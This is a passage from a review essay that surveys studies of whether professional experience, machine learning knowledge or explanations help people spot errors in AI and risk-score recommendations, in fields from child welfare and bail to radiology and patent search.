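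The county later discovered that its database had sometimes sent the tool zeros in place of real values, so some of the scores were wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used this error as a natural experiment, comparing the scores that workers saw with the scores the tool should have shown. If workers had followed the scores blindly, they would have investigated calls with the same displayed score equally often, whatever the correct score was.

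When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of the calls whose correct score was higher than the displayed one, but only about 30% of the others. This seems to have been good judgement, because more than half of the investigated families whose displayed scores were too low went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in that range.

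Workers were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all calls marked mandatory and 57% of those marked mandatory by mistake, overriding the other 43%. Investigating a mistakenly flagged call was not always a bad decision, because many of the scoring errors were small and a family just below the threshold may still need a visit. A later analysis, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022), found a slight automation bias where workers needed approval to override. But workers may have followed those flags to avoid asking a supervisor, not because they believed the score.

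Workers could have done all this without noticing anything wrong with a score. They had heard the call and could look up the family's records, which still contained the values that the tool had received as zeros. A worker who formed an opinion from these sources and gave the score only some weight would investigate more of the underestimated calls. Workers did give the scores some weight, as the share of calls they investigated among those that should have been marked mandatory rose from 58% before the tool arrived to 71% afterwards.

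We can't tell how much experience contributed, because the study had no inexperienced group for comparison. The call workers had learned to interpret the raw records before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well. The study does show that experienced staff with access to the underlying information can avoid many of a system's errors in real work.

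### Wrong suggestions about classified documents

Experts did worse when they had less information of their own. *Assessing the Impact of Automated Document Classification Decisions on Human Decision-Making* (Stites, Howell and Baxley, 2023) reports a study of 14 derivative classifiers at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. Derivative classifiers are technical experts who decide whether a document contains classified information. Each read 24 paragraphs about a weapon system, half with a correct suggestion, a quarter with a wrong one and a quarter with none.

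Correct suggestions made the experts better at telling classified paragraphs from unclassified ones, and wrong suggestions made them worse. The most dangerous error is to release a classified document. When a machine learning model wrongly labelled a classified paragraph as unclassified and displayed supporting information, such as a score and highlighted terms, the experts' accuracy fell by 25% compared with no suggestion. Their accuracy did not fall significantly when a rule-based system made the same error without supporting information. When a system wrongly labelled an unclassified paragraph as classified, the main effect was that experts took longer to clear it.

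In a second experiment, seven experts read whole documents of up to 113 pages with an interactive version of the classification guide. Wrong suggestions did not seem to reduce their accuracy this time, but the test was too small to rule out a large drop. Each expert saw at most two wrong suggestions, and the estimated effect ranged from an 85% fall in accuracy to a 113% rise. This experiment also used only the rule-based system. The experts were more confident when they accepted a wrong "unclassified" suggestion than when they correctly rejected one.

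Everyone in both experiments was a trained classifier, so the study provides no evidence on whether experience helps. In the first experiment, though, training and experience were not enough to prevent overreliance.

### Judges who override risk scores

Many US courts give judges a score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend or fail to appear. *Man and Machine*, a review of this research (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), points out that most of the tools use older statistical methods, not machine learning. The question of whether experience helps reviewers still applies, because these tools also base their predictions on past cases.

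Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 62 bail judges who decided whether to release defendants before trial in 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic city. By law, the judges could consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest. They overrode the algorithm in 18% of cases, detaining 12% of the defendants it recommended releasing and releasing 54% of those it recommended detaining.

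It is hard to know whether these overrides improved decisions, because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. The researchers dealt with this in three steps:

1. They used the fact that the court's rota assigned judges to similar defendants more or less at random, so differences in outcomes mostly reflected the judges.
2. Some judges released almost everyone. The researchers plotted each judge's misconduct rate against their release rate and extended the trend to a release rate of 100%. This estimated how much misconduct there would be if every defendant below a given risk score went free.
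3. They repeated this for a range of risk scores, then compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, so that a lenient judge would not look worse merely for being lenient.

By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done alone. On average, their decisions raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. This result held up well when the researchers changed their method. They also estimated that 69% of judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same share of defendants at random, but this fell to 41% without the adjustment for shifts and times. When they replaced the court's tool with a machine learning model that used the same information, 95% of judges did worse than the model.

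The study found no benefit from experience but can't rule out a large one. The researchers split the judges into those very likely to be worse than the algorithm and a better group containing the rest. Judges with more than the median experience were 0.7 percentage points more likely to be in the better group. The standard error was about 12 points, so the true difference could be anything from 23 points less likely to 24 points more likely.

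Judges who had been police officers were about 25 points less likely to be in the better group, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers controlled for the judges' other characteristics. If the effect is real, long experience of crime may be poor preparation for predicting what defendants will do.

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar in the data the algorithm used. The difference seems to have been how they used other information. In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the better ones put more weight on defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances, and the others put more weight on demographic details such as race.

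Overrides are harder to judge in sentencing, where judges can also consider punishment and deterrence. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that judges departed from sentencing recommendations in systematic ways, which suggested that they had other aims. Introducing risk scores did not detectably improve public safety or reduce imprisonment. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have had at most modest effects on judges' decisions, and that we know little about how judges differ in their responses.

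### Tutors and investors

Tutors resisted wrong AI advice better than people without tutoring experience, but they were less accurate overall. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online to judge whether tutors' messages to students were effective praise, such as praise for effort rather than ability. After reading guidelines with examples, participants judged 20 messages without AI and 80 with a label from GPT-4, which was right 80% of the time and sometimes came with an explanation.

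| Share judged correctly | Tutors alone | Tutors with AI | Others alone | Others with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All messages | 69.6% | 71.6% | 71.4% | 75.5% |
| Messages where the AI was right | 74.9% | 81.9% | 77.7% | 89.2% |
| Messages where the AI was wrong | 48.4% | 30.5% | 46.4% | 20.4% |

The figures with AI are averages over the four ways of displaying its advice. (The overall averages that Chen and colleagues report, 71.2% for tutors and 74.7% for the others, include the messages judged without AI.)

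The tutors were no better than the other group at telling right advice from wrong, and both groups had a discrimination score (d′) of about 0.4. The tutors were just less willing to follow the AI's advice, which helped them when the advice was wrong but hurt them more when it was right. Neither group reached the 80% they would have scored by accepting every label.

This is weak evidence about domain expertise, because without AI the tutors were no more accurate than the others. They were also younger, with an average age of 22 compared with 39 for the other group, so something other than tutoring experience could explain their reluctance. The study does show that people with professional training can be more sceptical of a system without being better at the task.

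People who considered themselves less expert also followed AI more in an investment experiment. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) asked 240 people who had invested in shares to rank three pharmaceutical companies as long-term investments. Participants then discussed their ranking with an AI and ranked the companies again. The AI argued for one of the six possible rankings, which the researchers rotated, and presented it as its own judgement. By chance, this ranking sometimes matched the participant's.

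The researchers measured how far each investor's ranking was from the AI's by adding up how many places each company was from its position in the AI's ranking. Swapping two neighbouring companies gives a total of two, and the maximum is four. Beginners and intermediate investors moved 1.40 closer to the AI on average, and advanced investors and experts moved 0.96 closer. Of the less expert investors, 52% changed their ranking, compared with 39% of the more expert ones. These differences could be due to chance once we allow for the number of outcomes the researchers tested. But the less expert investors reported feeling significantly more influenced, and they gained more confidence from the conversation.

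None of the rankings was objectively correct, so the experiment measured influence rather than accuracy. But the researchers assigned the AI's position in rotation, so that position was no evidence that a ranking was good. People who moved towards it were responding to the arguments, or to how convinced the AI seemed. Participants rated their own expertise, as in Wolczynski and colleagues' finance experiment, so confidence may again explain part of the difference.

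### Errors at the start

A system's early performance may also affect whether people follow it, and this seems to matter more for people who can recognise its mistakes. In *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, Nourani, King and Ragan (2020) showed 111 people 40 pictures of insects and similar animals. About half the participants had taken at least a year of university courses in entomology, and the rest, mostly computing students, knew little about it. Each picture had a label that supposedly came from an image classifier, and 21 of the labels were wrong. Some participants saw all the correct labels first, and others saw all the wrong ones first.

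The order made little difference to the novices, who trusted the system and overestimated its accuracy either way. Experienced participants who saw the correct labels first had high trust at the start and lowered it as the errors appeared. Those who saw the errors first had low trust at the start and barely raised it, although the last 19 labels were all correct. One participant in this group noticed that the system "got much better towards the end" but no longer trusted it.

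Experienced people who see a system perform badly at first might therefore reject its good advice later. However, the researchers measured trust, not decisions. Lasting distrust was also fairly reasonable, because the system had been wrong about more than half of the pictures. The novices' trust was harder to justify, but they had little chance of spotting the errors because they didn't know the animals.

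### Does feedback explain the differences?

If Kahneman and Klein are right that sound intuition depends on quick, clear feedback, experience should help most in fields where people soon learn whether their decisions were correct. None of these studies measured feedback, so the middle column of the table below is a rough judgement based on the nature of the work. The table also includes the IT support experiment.

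| Field | How people learn whether they were right | More experienced or expert people |
|---|---|---|
| IT support | Within minutes or hours, usually clearly | Solved more of the tickets they attempted with the tool, but the most experienced often declined to use it |
| Identifying insects | Soon, by checking a reference or asking a specialist | Adjusted their trust to errors, unless the errors came first |
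| Judging praise | Students react at once, but effects on motivation are slow and unclear | Followed the AI less, with no better discrimination |
| Child welfare calls | From investigations, but seldom when nobody investigates | No comparison |
| Bail | Weeks or months later, and only for released defendants | No detectable difference |
| Long-term investment | After years, with a large element of luck | Perhaps moved less towards the AI |
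| Classified documents | Only if someone later finds the mistake | No comparison |

The results for IT support and bail fit this idea best. Bail judges get slow feedback, and it is one-sided because they can never learn whether someone they detained would have caused trouble. Some also seem to learn the wrong lesson from the cases they do hear about. In Angelova and colleagues' study, the less accurate judges detained more low-risk defendants after a hearing for someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, with no detectable fall in misconduct. More years of such feedback might not improve a judge's predictions.

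Reading mammograms fits this pattern less well, because radiologists may wait years to learn that they missed a cancer, yet the very experienced ones in Dratsch and colleagues' trial did much better than the less experienced ones when the AI was wrong. However, radiologists get faster feedback when they recall a woman for tests, and they can study old images with known outcomes, so their feedback may be better than the long wait suggests.

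Another possibility is that experience helps more with diagnosis than with forecasting. De-Arteaga and colleagues distinguish tasks where the answer already exists, and a person could in principle know it, from predictions about what people will do, where some uncertainty is unavoidable. A mammogram either shows a cancer or doesn't when the radiologist reads it, even if confirmation takes a long time, but even a skilled judge can't know for certain who will miss a court date. This distinction explains the results for mammograms and bail, but not why tutors were no better than other people at judging praise. Forecasting tasks also tend to have slower feedback, so to tell the two explanations apart we would need to study many more fields, or run an experiment that varied feedback within one field.

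## Can knowledge of machine learning, or an explanation, replace domain experience?

An organisation short of experienced reviewers might teach newcomers how machine learning works, or buy a system that explains its predictions. Either would replace domain experience if it made newcomers as accurate as experienced people using the same system. Few experiments make exactly that comparison, but some measured people's knowledge of both machine learning and the domain, and one gave people the same kind of explanation for familiar and unfamiliar material.

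### Searching for earlier patents

Choudhury, Starr and Agarwal (2020), in *Machine Learning and Human Capital Complementarities*, compared knowledge of machine learning with domain experience in patent examination. To decide whether an invention is new, an examiner searches for prior art, the earlier patents and publications that already describe it. A machine learning tool can help by finding earlier documents whose text resembles the claims in the application.

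Applicants write those claims and want the patent, so they may leave out the usual term for a component. This makes the closest earlier patent harder for such a tool to find. For example, an application might describe a "helical fastening member" and never mention screws. Choudhury and colleagues call this problem input incompleteness. The tool still finds the documents most similar in wording, but they may not be the most relevant.

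In the experiment, novices searched for prior art with either a machine learning tool or an older search method. Some received expert advice, and some had a technical background. The tool was biased towards documents that resembled the claims, and finding the most relevant prior art took domain expertise. Technical skills also mattered, and the researchers call them vintage-specific, meaning they suit a particular generation of technology.

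If machine learning knowledge and domain experience both matter, neither can fully replace the other. Someone who understands how the tool compares text could guess that odd wording will mislead it, but wouldn't know which missing word to add. An engineer who knows the word may not realise that the tool needs it.

The result offers more hope that people can do without experience. The novices who received advice could use an expert's knowledge without spending years in the field themselves, but they still needed an expert to supply it. People doing a search also have more control than most reviewers, because they can correct the input and search again, while a doctor who sees a wrong label can often only accept or reject it.

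*Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts* (Ford and Keane, 2022) describes an experiment in which Dikmen and Burns also gave domain knowledge to non-experts. Participants made investments with help from an AI assistant that was sometimes wrong. Some also read why each factor mattered to the decision. They made fewer risky investments than the others, sometimes against the assistant's advice. They also trusted the assistant less, so they may simply have become more cautious.

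### Do people who know machine learning catch more errors?

Suresh, Lao and Liccardi (2020), in *Misplaced Trust*, gave 175 adults two tasks that need no professional training: telling apart similar animals, such as leopards and jaguars, and judging which of two photographs showed more people. Participants first answered 11 questions on machine learning and 11 on mathematics and logic. During the tasks, they received recommendations from real image-recognition models, but the researchers chose the images so that half of the recommendations were wrong.

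| Share answered correctly | Animals | Crowds |
|---|---|---|
| No recommendation | 59% | 72% |
| Right recommendation | 91% | 90% |
| Wrong recommendation | 22% | 35% |

People were usually wrong after a wrong recommendation, even though they would usually have been right alone. In practice the models would do less harm, because they were right on 72% to 93% of similar images. If a model were right 80% of the time, the rates in the table imply that people using it would be right about 77% of the time for animals and 79% for crowds. That is better than people did alone, but no better than accepting every recommendation.

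The 19 participants with the highest machine learning scores resisted wrong recommendations best. They did significantly better than three of the other four groups, although the groups had not differed detectably without recommendations. This is some evidence that ML knowledge helps people resist wrong recommendations when nobody has much domain experience. But even these participants gave the recommended answer significantly more often when they could see it.

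All 19 also scored well on mathematics and logic, so we can't tell which kind of knowledge helped them. Among the other participants, people with medium machine learning scores did not do detectably better than people with low ones once the researchers accounted for mathematics. Mathematics seemed to help some people with medium machine learning scores, but only after they had watched videos about the model. The comparison also covers only wrong recommendations, so the top group may have been more sceptical of all recommendations, not better at telling wrong ones from right ones.

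People's ratings of their own machine learning knowledge were a poor guide to their test scores. The group with the lowest scores had more self-described experts than either of the other two groups, although it was also the largest. Studies that only ask people how much they know may therefore miss an effect of machine learning knowledge.

In their used-car experiment, Mishra and colleagues asked the 240 buyers to rate their familiarity with judging used-car prices and with AI. Neither rating predicted how often buyers decided correctly. Buyers who rated their familiarity with used-car prices one standard deviation above average had 1% higher odds of being right (95% confidence interval 6% lower to 9% higher). For familiarity with AI, the odds were 5% higher (3% lower to 14% higher). Even the upper end of each interval is a gain of only two or three percentage points in accuracy.

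Buyers who knew more about cars did reject wrong advice more often. Buyers rejected 39% of wrong advice on average, and the estimate implies about 43% for someone one standard deviation above average in car knowledge. Since only a quarter of the advice was wrong, this would raise overall accuracy by about one percentage point, too little for the experiment to detect. Rejecting slightly more of the correct advice would cancel that gain. No professional dealers took part, so the experiment also can't show what years of professional experience would add.

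*When Does Uncertainty Matter?*, the study of apartment rents, measured how much people agreed with the model, not whether they caught its errors. Among its 95 participants, those who had worked with machine learning a few times revised their estimates most after seeing the model's. Those with little or no understanding of machine learning revised least, and those with the most experience fell in between. This pattern could easily be due to chance (p = 0.09), and only 13 people were in the least experienced group.

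In *When Does Uncertainty Matter?*, people estimated apartment rents with help from a model. By the end, their estimates were about equally close to the model's, whatever their experience with machine learning and whether or not they had lived in the area. The paper describes this as an equalising effect that let non-experts perform as well as experts. But the researchers treated the model's estimate as the true rent, so participants had no wrong advice to catch. If the model had been badly wrong about some apartments, local knowledge might have mattered a great deal.

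Some participants also saw a graph of the model's uncertainty. One version showed two different rents as likely and the marked estimate, halfway between them, as very unlikely. People who saw this graph still ended up at least as close to the marked estimate as people who saw no graph. They may have misread it, but nearly all participants said they understood probability, and the bonus payments rewarded avoiding large errors, which makes the halfway point a sensible guess.

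### Short lessons and warnings

Few newcomers will learn as much about machine learning as the most knowledgeable group in Suresh and colleagues' study, so a more practical question is whether a short lesson helps. The videos in that study resembled such a lesson. For some recommendations, participants could or had to watch four clips of 15 to 45 seconds each. The clips covered how the model worked, what data it had learned from, how accurate it was on similar images, and the probabilities or head counts behind the recommendation.

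The clips did not make people more accurate when the recommendation was wrong. If anything, people followed more recommendations, both right and wrong. The clearest increase was eight percentage points on the crowd task, among people who had to watch all four clips.

People also seemed to ignore the clip about accuracy. Those who had watched it followed models that were right on 93% of similar images about as much as models that were right on 72%.

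The clip about the individual recommendation could better help people spot errors, because half of the wrong recommendations had a visible reason for doubt. The model had given both answers very low and nearly equal probabilities (for animals), or a photograph was dark, blurred or otherwise flawed (for crowds). People rejected these recommendations more often than other wrong ones, 28% compared with 15% for animals and 41% compared with 30% for crowds.

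If they had watched the clip, participants who knew more mathematics and machine learning tended to reject more of these doubtful recommendations, while those who knew less tended to accept more. We would expect this if people need some background to use information about a model's confidence. But only two of the ten comparisons were statistically significant, and participants could sometimes choose whether to watch, so those who watched may already have been less sure of their answers.

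Longer courses don't guarantee protection either. Planted errors in ChatGPT's advice misled physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on language models.

A specific warning may help more. *Can Less Be More?*, by de Vries, Franke and Schrills, cites research by Kupfer and others on hiring with AI. In that research, both experts and novices reviewed applicants more thoroughly and showed less automation bias when they were aware of possible system errors. Detailed instructions helped novices in particular. More thorough review should help people use what they know about a field, but it can't give them knowledge they lack.

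### Explanations in an unfamiliar script

Judging an explanation may take domain knowledge. Ford and Keane tested this with 96 native English speakers, who judged whether a classifier had correctly classified handwritten digits, some in ordinary Arabic numerals and others in Kannada, an Indian script. Before each set, participants saw a labelled example of every digit. As an explanation for each classification, they saw the three most similar images from the model's training data. The classifier misclassified nine of the 21 images in each script.

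With familiar digits, people recognised nearly all of the correct classifications and 77% of the errors. With unfamiliar Kannada digits, they recognised 90% of the correct classifications but only 43% of the errors. (The percentages for correct classifications leave out answers at the midpoint of the rating scale.) The discrimination score, d′, is about 3.4 for familiar digits and 1.1 for Kannada, so people were much worse at telling correct classifications from errors in Kannada, not merely more willing to accept the classifier's output.

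The same people judged both scripts, so differences in age, confidence or general ability can't explain the gap, as they might in most studies of experience. The researchers also matched the two sets of images on a standard measure of visual similarity. But participants had read one script since childhood and had only just seen the other, so the result is a poor guide to the much smaller difference between five and fifteen years in a profession.

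Everyone in the study saw explanations, so it can't show whether they helped or hurt people's ability to catch the Kannada errors. Ford and Keane report that in earlier experiments with familiar digits, people who saw such explanations rated the classifier's errors as less incorrect than did people who saw none.

The study does show that three similar examples didn't make up for not knowing the script. A reader of Arabic numerals knows that a 2 can have a loop at the bottom. Someone new to Kannada doesn't know which variations matter, so they can't tell whether the examples show the same digit as the image in question.

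People were mostly unaware of this difficulty. They rated explanations of errors as slightly more helpful for Kannada digits than for familiar ones (3.7 versus 3.5 out of 5). They also spent about 15 seconds on each error in both scripts.

### Explanations for people who know the work

If people need to know a field to judge an explanation, those with experience in it should benefit most from explanations. *The Role of Domain Expertise in Trusting and Following Explainable AI* (Bayer, Gimpel and Markgraf, 2022) draws a similar conclusion from an online experiment. Participants with more domain expertise trusted the system less, and the paper suggests that explanations are vital for such people but may be overrated for people with little expertise. Ford and Keane report that explanations in this experiment raised trust only among experts. Higher trust could reduce underreliance, but it doesn't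 by itself make someone better at spotting errors.

By contrast, research on skin cancer that Mishra and colleagues cite found that more detailed output from an AI helped the least experienced people most. The two findings are compatible because newcomers have the most room to improve, and they can improve just by agreeing more often with a good model. In Xu and colleagues' study, for example, written explanations made lay participants follow advice more often, whether it was right or wrong.

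Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, tested explanations on people doing a version of their own jobs. At a Siemens electronics factory, 48 workers each checked 200 product images for defects. In a second experiment, 113 radiologists in the United States each checked 50 chest X-rays for lung lesions. Everyone saw an AI's score for each image, and some participants, chosen at random, also saw a heat map.

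| | Right predictions followed | Wrong predictions overruled | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory workers, score only | 93.5% | 86.4% | 88.6% |
| Factory workers, with heat map | 98.6% | 96.9% | 96.3% |
| Radiologists, score only | 72.4% | 57.7% | 79.1% |
| Radiologists, with heat map | 82.1% | 50.8% | 83.8% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on each of two kinds of image, such as X-rays with and without lesions, so that the more common kind doesn't dominate. By this measure, the AI alone scored 95.6% in the factory and 82.2% on the X-rays. Both groups scored slightly higher than the AI alone when they were shown heat maps, and lower when they weren't.

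The heat maps seem to have worked differently in the two jobs. With them, factory workers followed more correct predictions and overruled more wrong ones, and their d′ rose from about 2.6 to 4.1. Radiologists also followed more correct predictions but overruled slightly fewer wrong ones, and their d′ rose only from about 0.8 to 0.9. Most of the radiologists' improvement therefore came from agreeing more often with an AI that was usually right, as it did for the used-car buyers.

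A likely reason is that the factory workers could check what the heat map showed. They had a picture of a faultless product, so they could compare the highlighted spot with it to see whether a component was missing. A radiologist who looks at a highlighted shadow still has to decide whether it is a lesion. Mishra and colleagues make a similar point about used cars. Their explanations showed buyers how the system had reached its verdict, but gave them no new evidence about the car.

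Neither of Senoner and colleagues' experiments included newcomers. A person in their first week at the factory, given the same reference picture and heat map, might have done as well as the regular workers, which would clearly show an explanation replacing experience. A newcomer seems much less likely to do as well with the X-rays, because nobody can learn what a lesion looks like from the heat map.

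De Vries and colleagues compared eleven doctors with ten medical students, all of whom used two versions of a system that gave advice about broken forearms in children. One version recommended a single diagnosis and treatment and gave reasons for the recommendation. The other let participants propose their own answers and gave feedback on each.

The researchers conclude that only the students tended to rely too much on the version that left more of the decision to them, but the difference between the groups on cases with wrong advice could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21). The experiment had 21 participants, who each saw only a few wrong recommendations, so it could have missed even a large difference, and the researchers call it underpowered. The experiment therefore gives little reason to choose one design for experts and another for novices.

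Child welfare screeners favoured explanations that suited the way they already worked. For *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) spent a year working with 19 social workers and supervisors in a Colorado county that was introducing a risk score like Allegheny's. The score came from a model that used 461 pieces of information about a family. The researchers also watched screeners work without the model. Teams spent five to ten minutes on a case, much of it identifying factors that made abuse more or less likely, such as a very young child or a trusted adult in the home, and weighing them against each other.

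Zytek and colleagues built five displays to accompany the score. The most useful for this work showed how much each factor had raised or lowered the score. Screeners needed no training in machine learning to compare that list with their own. For example, a screener who saw that an old court case had raised a score might know that it involved someone who had since left the household. The explanation would then let the screener use that knowledge to judge the score. But a display that screeners find useful doesn't necessarily improve their decisions. In Chen and colleagues' think-aloud study, people sometimes disagreed with an explanation of this kind and followed the prediction anyway.

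### Reviewing cases and testing systems

These results suggest that domain knowledge is most useful for reviewing single cases, and ML knowledge for choosing, testing and monitoring a system. General facts about a model seldom show whether a particular prediction is wrong, which may be one reason Suresh and colleagues' videos didn't help.

Monitoring a model's accuracy is different because the evidence is spread over many cases. Suppose accuracy falls from 90% to 80% after a hospital buys new scanners. A doctor who sees ten predictions a week should expect two errors instead of one, but two or more errors would occur in about a quarter of weeks even at the old accuracy. Someone who checks 200 predictions should expect 40 errors instead of 20, and 40 errors would almost never occur by chance at the old accuracy. Long clinical experience doesn't teach a doctor to make this check or to judge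 how many cases it requires.

Experienced staff can also work around a fault without finding it, as the call workers in Allegheny County may have done. Someone still had to find the fault in the data to correct the scores for every family.

The division isn't complete, because testing a system also takes domain knowledge to supply the right answers. In the used-car study, three automotive experts judged whether each asking price was fair, and four medical experts prepared the fracture cases for de Vries and colleagues. A machine learning specialist working alone could calculate an error rate from those answers but couldn't easily tell whether they were right.

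ML knowledge can also matter when judging a single case. Used-car buyers who saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and the specifications rejected wrong advice only 25% of the time when those verdicts agreed, compared with 37.5% among buyers who saw only the overall verdict on the same kind of listing. The agreement was no reason for confidence, because the researchers had chosen the listings so that the overall verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not the other two agreed, and all three came from the same language model.

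Someone who knows that outputs from one model can share the same mistake has a reason to discount agreement among them. Knowing about cars doesn't provide that reason. The experiment doesn't settle whether people who understand machine learning would think of it while judging a car.

Researchers have better experimental evidence about judging single cases than about choosing between models, designing a test or noticing a slow decline in accuracy. Domain knowledge clearly helped people judge single cases in the patent and handwriting studies, and ML knowledge perhaps helped the top scorers in Suresh and colleagues' experiment, but none of these experiments asked people to do the other three jobs. The main reason to think ML knowledge matters most for those jobs is what they involve. Examples such as DeGrave and colleagues' skin classifiers also support this view, since machine learning researchers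 had to reveal the cues the classifiers used before dermatologists could judge them.

A direct test would compare people with only domain experience, only ML knowledge, both or neither on two jobs, reviewing single cases and testing the system. If this division of jobs is right, domain experience should matter more for reviewing cases, and ML knowledge more for testing the system. The experiment would also test the stronger claim that nobody can decide accurately without domain experience. None of these studies has shown that people with ML knowledge but no domain experience can review single cases as well as experienced people.

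## What kind of experience matters, and how much?

Researchers measure experience in different ways, and each measure can miss part of it. Dratsch and colleagues grouped radiologists by how long they had practised. Leroy and colleagues grouped participants by whether they had finished training, and Wolczynski and colleagues by how good participants thought they were with money.

| Measure | Who counts as experienced | What it can miss |
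|---|---|---|
| Years in practice | Someone who has done the job for longer | How much of that time went on this task, and whether they learned from it |
| Career grade | Someone who has finished training or holds a senior post | Differences between people of the same grade |
| Specialty | Someone whose training covered the task | Differences within the specialty |
| Cases seen | Someone who has handled more cases | How hard the cases were, and whether the person learned the outcomes |
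| Self-rating | Someone who feels expert | Confidence without skill |
| Measured skill | Someone who does well on test cases without the system | Luck, unless there are many test cases |

Even the number of years of experience someone has depends on which experience is counted. The radiologists in *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists’ performance in BI-RADS 4 classification* averaged 9.4 years in radiology but only 3.3 years of reading mammograms, the task in the study.

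Some researchers don't define expertise. Díaz and Smith reviewed 112 papers in *What Makes An Expert?* (2024), mostly ones in which experts or non-experts helped to build or test machine learning systems. They found no explicit criteria for who counted as an expert in 51 of the papers, and in 29 of those they couldn't infer a definition from the rest of the paper either.

### When the measures disagree

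When reading a chest X-ray, an emergency physician who has practised for 20 years is more expert than a radiologist who has practised for three if expertise is measured by years of practice, but less expert if it is measured by specialty.

In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) gave chest X-rays with correct advice to 222 radiologists and physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Being a radiologist multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 2.2. Each extra year of practice multiplied them by 0.99, which was not a significant effect (95% confidence interval 0.97 to 1.01). Even at the top of that interval, a radiologist would have almost twice the odds of an emergency physician with ten more years of practice. A study that measured these doctors' experience only in years would therefore have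 missed the clear benefit of specializing in radiology.

All the advice was correct, so the result can't show who would catch an error. The analysis also assumes that a year of practice helps everyone equally, which is doubtful. In their earlier X-ray trial, Gaube and colleagues found that more years of practice was associated with higher accuracy among radiologists but not among the other physicians. We would expect this if years of practice help mainly when people spend them doing the task.

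People with more years of experience can also have less measured skill. In *Effect of spatial resolution on the diagnostic performance of machine-learning radiomics model*, a study of lung cancer scans, a radiologist with 26 years' experience became significantly more accurate with a model's help. A colleague with 15 years' experience was more accurate to begin with and did not improve significantly. Two people are too few to establish a trend, but this result can be described as either the more experienced or the less skilled reader gaining more.

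### Counting the medical studies

Expertise was the most commonly studied factor in the research that Jackson and colleagues reviewed. Of the 45 medical studies, 34 examined it, usually by comparing doctors with different years of experience or levels of training. The table shows how many studies found each result.

| Outcome | Higher for experts | Similar, or no clear link | Higher for non-experts |
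|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement in performance with AI | 2 | 9 | 6 |
| Agreement with the AI's advice | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Trust in the AI, or how helpful they found it | 0 | 1 | 4 |

Jackson and colleagues conclude that experts generally trust AI less and accept its advice less often. They add that this may be sensible for experts as a group, who usually have less to gain from the advice. The study counts support the conclusion about trust, although only five studies address it. The studies on following advice are evenly split.

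"No clear link" can mean that there was no difference or that the study was too small to find one. If AI helped non-experts more in all 17 studies of performance, but each study had only a 35% chance of detecting this, about six would find the difference and 11 would not, which is not far from the actual count. This would not explain the two studies in which experts gained more, so the true effect probably varies with the task or the system.

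A tally also counts every study equally. The review required at least 30 participants, so it would have excluded Dratsch and colleagues' mammogram trial, which had 27 radiologists. Among studies that met the minimum, one with 30 doctors counts as much as one with 300. A large difference counts as much as a small one, and a comparison of specialists with general physicians counts as much as a comparison of senior doctors with students.

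Small decisions about how to classify studies can change the totals. In the preprint of the same review, Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2025) counted four studies in which experts agreed with the AI less and seven with no clear link. The published version has five of each, although it still covers 45 studies.

The performance row also measures improvement, while the claim about experience concerns the accuracy of final decisions. If AI raises non-experts' accuracy from 65% to 75% and experts' from 80% to 85%, non-experts gain twice as much but are still ten points less accurate. So the six studies in which non-experts gained more are compatible with the claim.

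Pooling studies' results takes their size into account, but the result can still depend on which factors the analysis includes. *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures*, a meta-analysis, found no significant difference between junior and senior doctors using AI when it considered seniority alone (p = 0.165). When it also adjusted for whether doctors were reading X-rays or more detailed scans, juniors did significantly worse than seniors (p = 0.005). The juniors and seniors often came from different studies, so differences in patients or AI systems could also have contributed.

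### Who benefits from AI?

*Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) directly tested whether experience predicts who benefits. In the study, 140 radiologists each read 60 chest X-rays and estimated the probability, from 0 to 100, of findings such as a collapsed lung or a broken rib. An AI also estimated the probability of 15 of these findings. Most of the radiologists saw its estimates for half of their X-rays, and 33 read all of theirs both with and without the estimates.

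The researchers measured error as the distance between a radiologist's estimate and the average estimate of five chest specialists, each with at least ten years' experience. Without AI, most radiologists' average errors were around 10 points.

AI helped some radiologists and harmed others. If the researchers could have sorted the radiologists perfectly by how much they benefited, AI would have reduced the average error by 0.47 points in the half who benefited more and increased it by 0.36 points in the other half. The researchers tried to predict who would benefit using three characteristics: more than six years' experience (the median), specialisation in chest radiology, and previous use of AI tools. None of these predicted the overall benefit, alone or together. When all three were combined, average error fell by 0.07 points among the radiologists expected to benefit more and by 0.09 points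 among the others.

Given the uncertainty in these two figures, the true difference between the groups could be as large as about 0.45 points in either direction, roughly half the difference that perfect sorting would reveal. So experience is clearly a poor way to pick out who benefits, but it could still have a moderate effect.

The result is also weak evidence on whether experience helps people catch the AI's errors, because the AI was seldom badly wrong. Its estimate was within 20 points of the specialists' average for 176,130 assessments and more than 80 points away for only 371. In those rare cases, the AI's advice increased radiologists' errors by about 17 points. Experience could have reduced this harm without noticeably changing the average over all cases.

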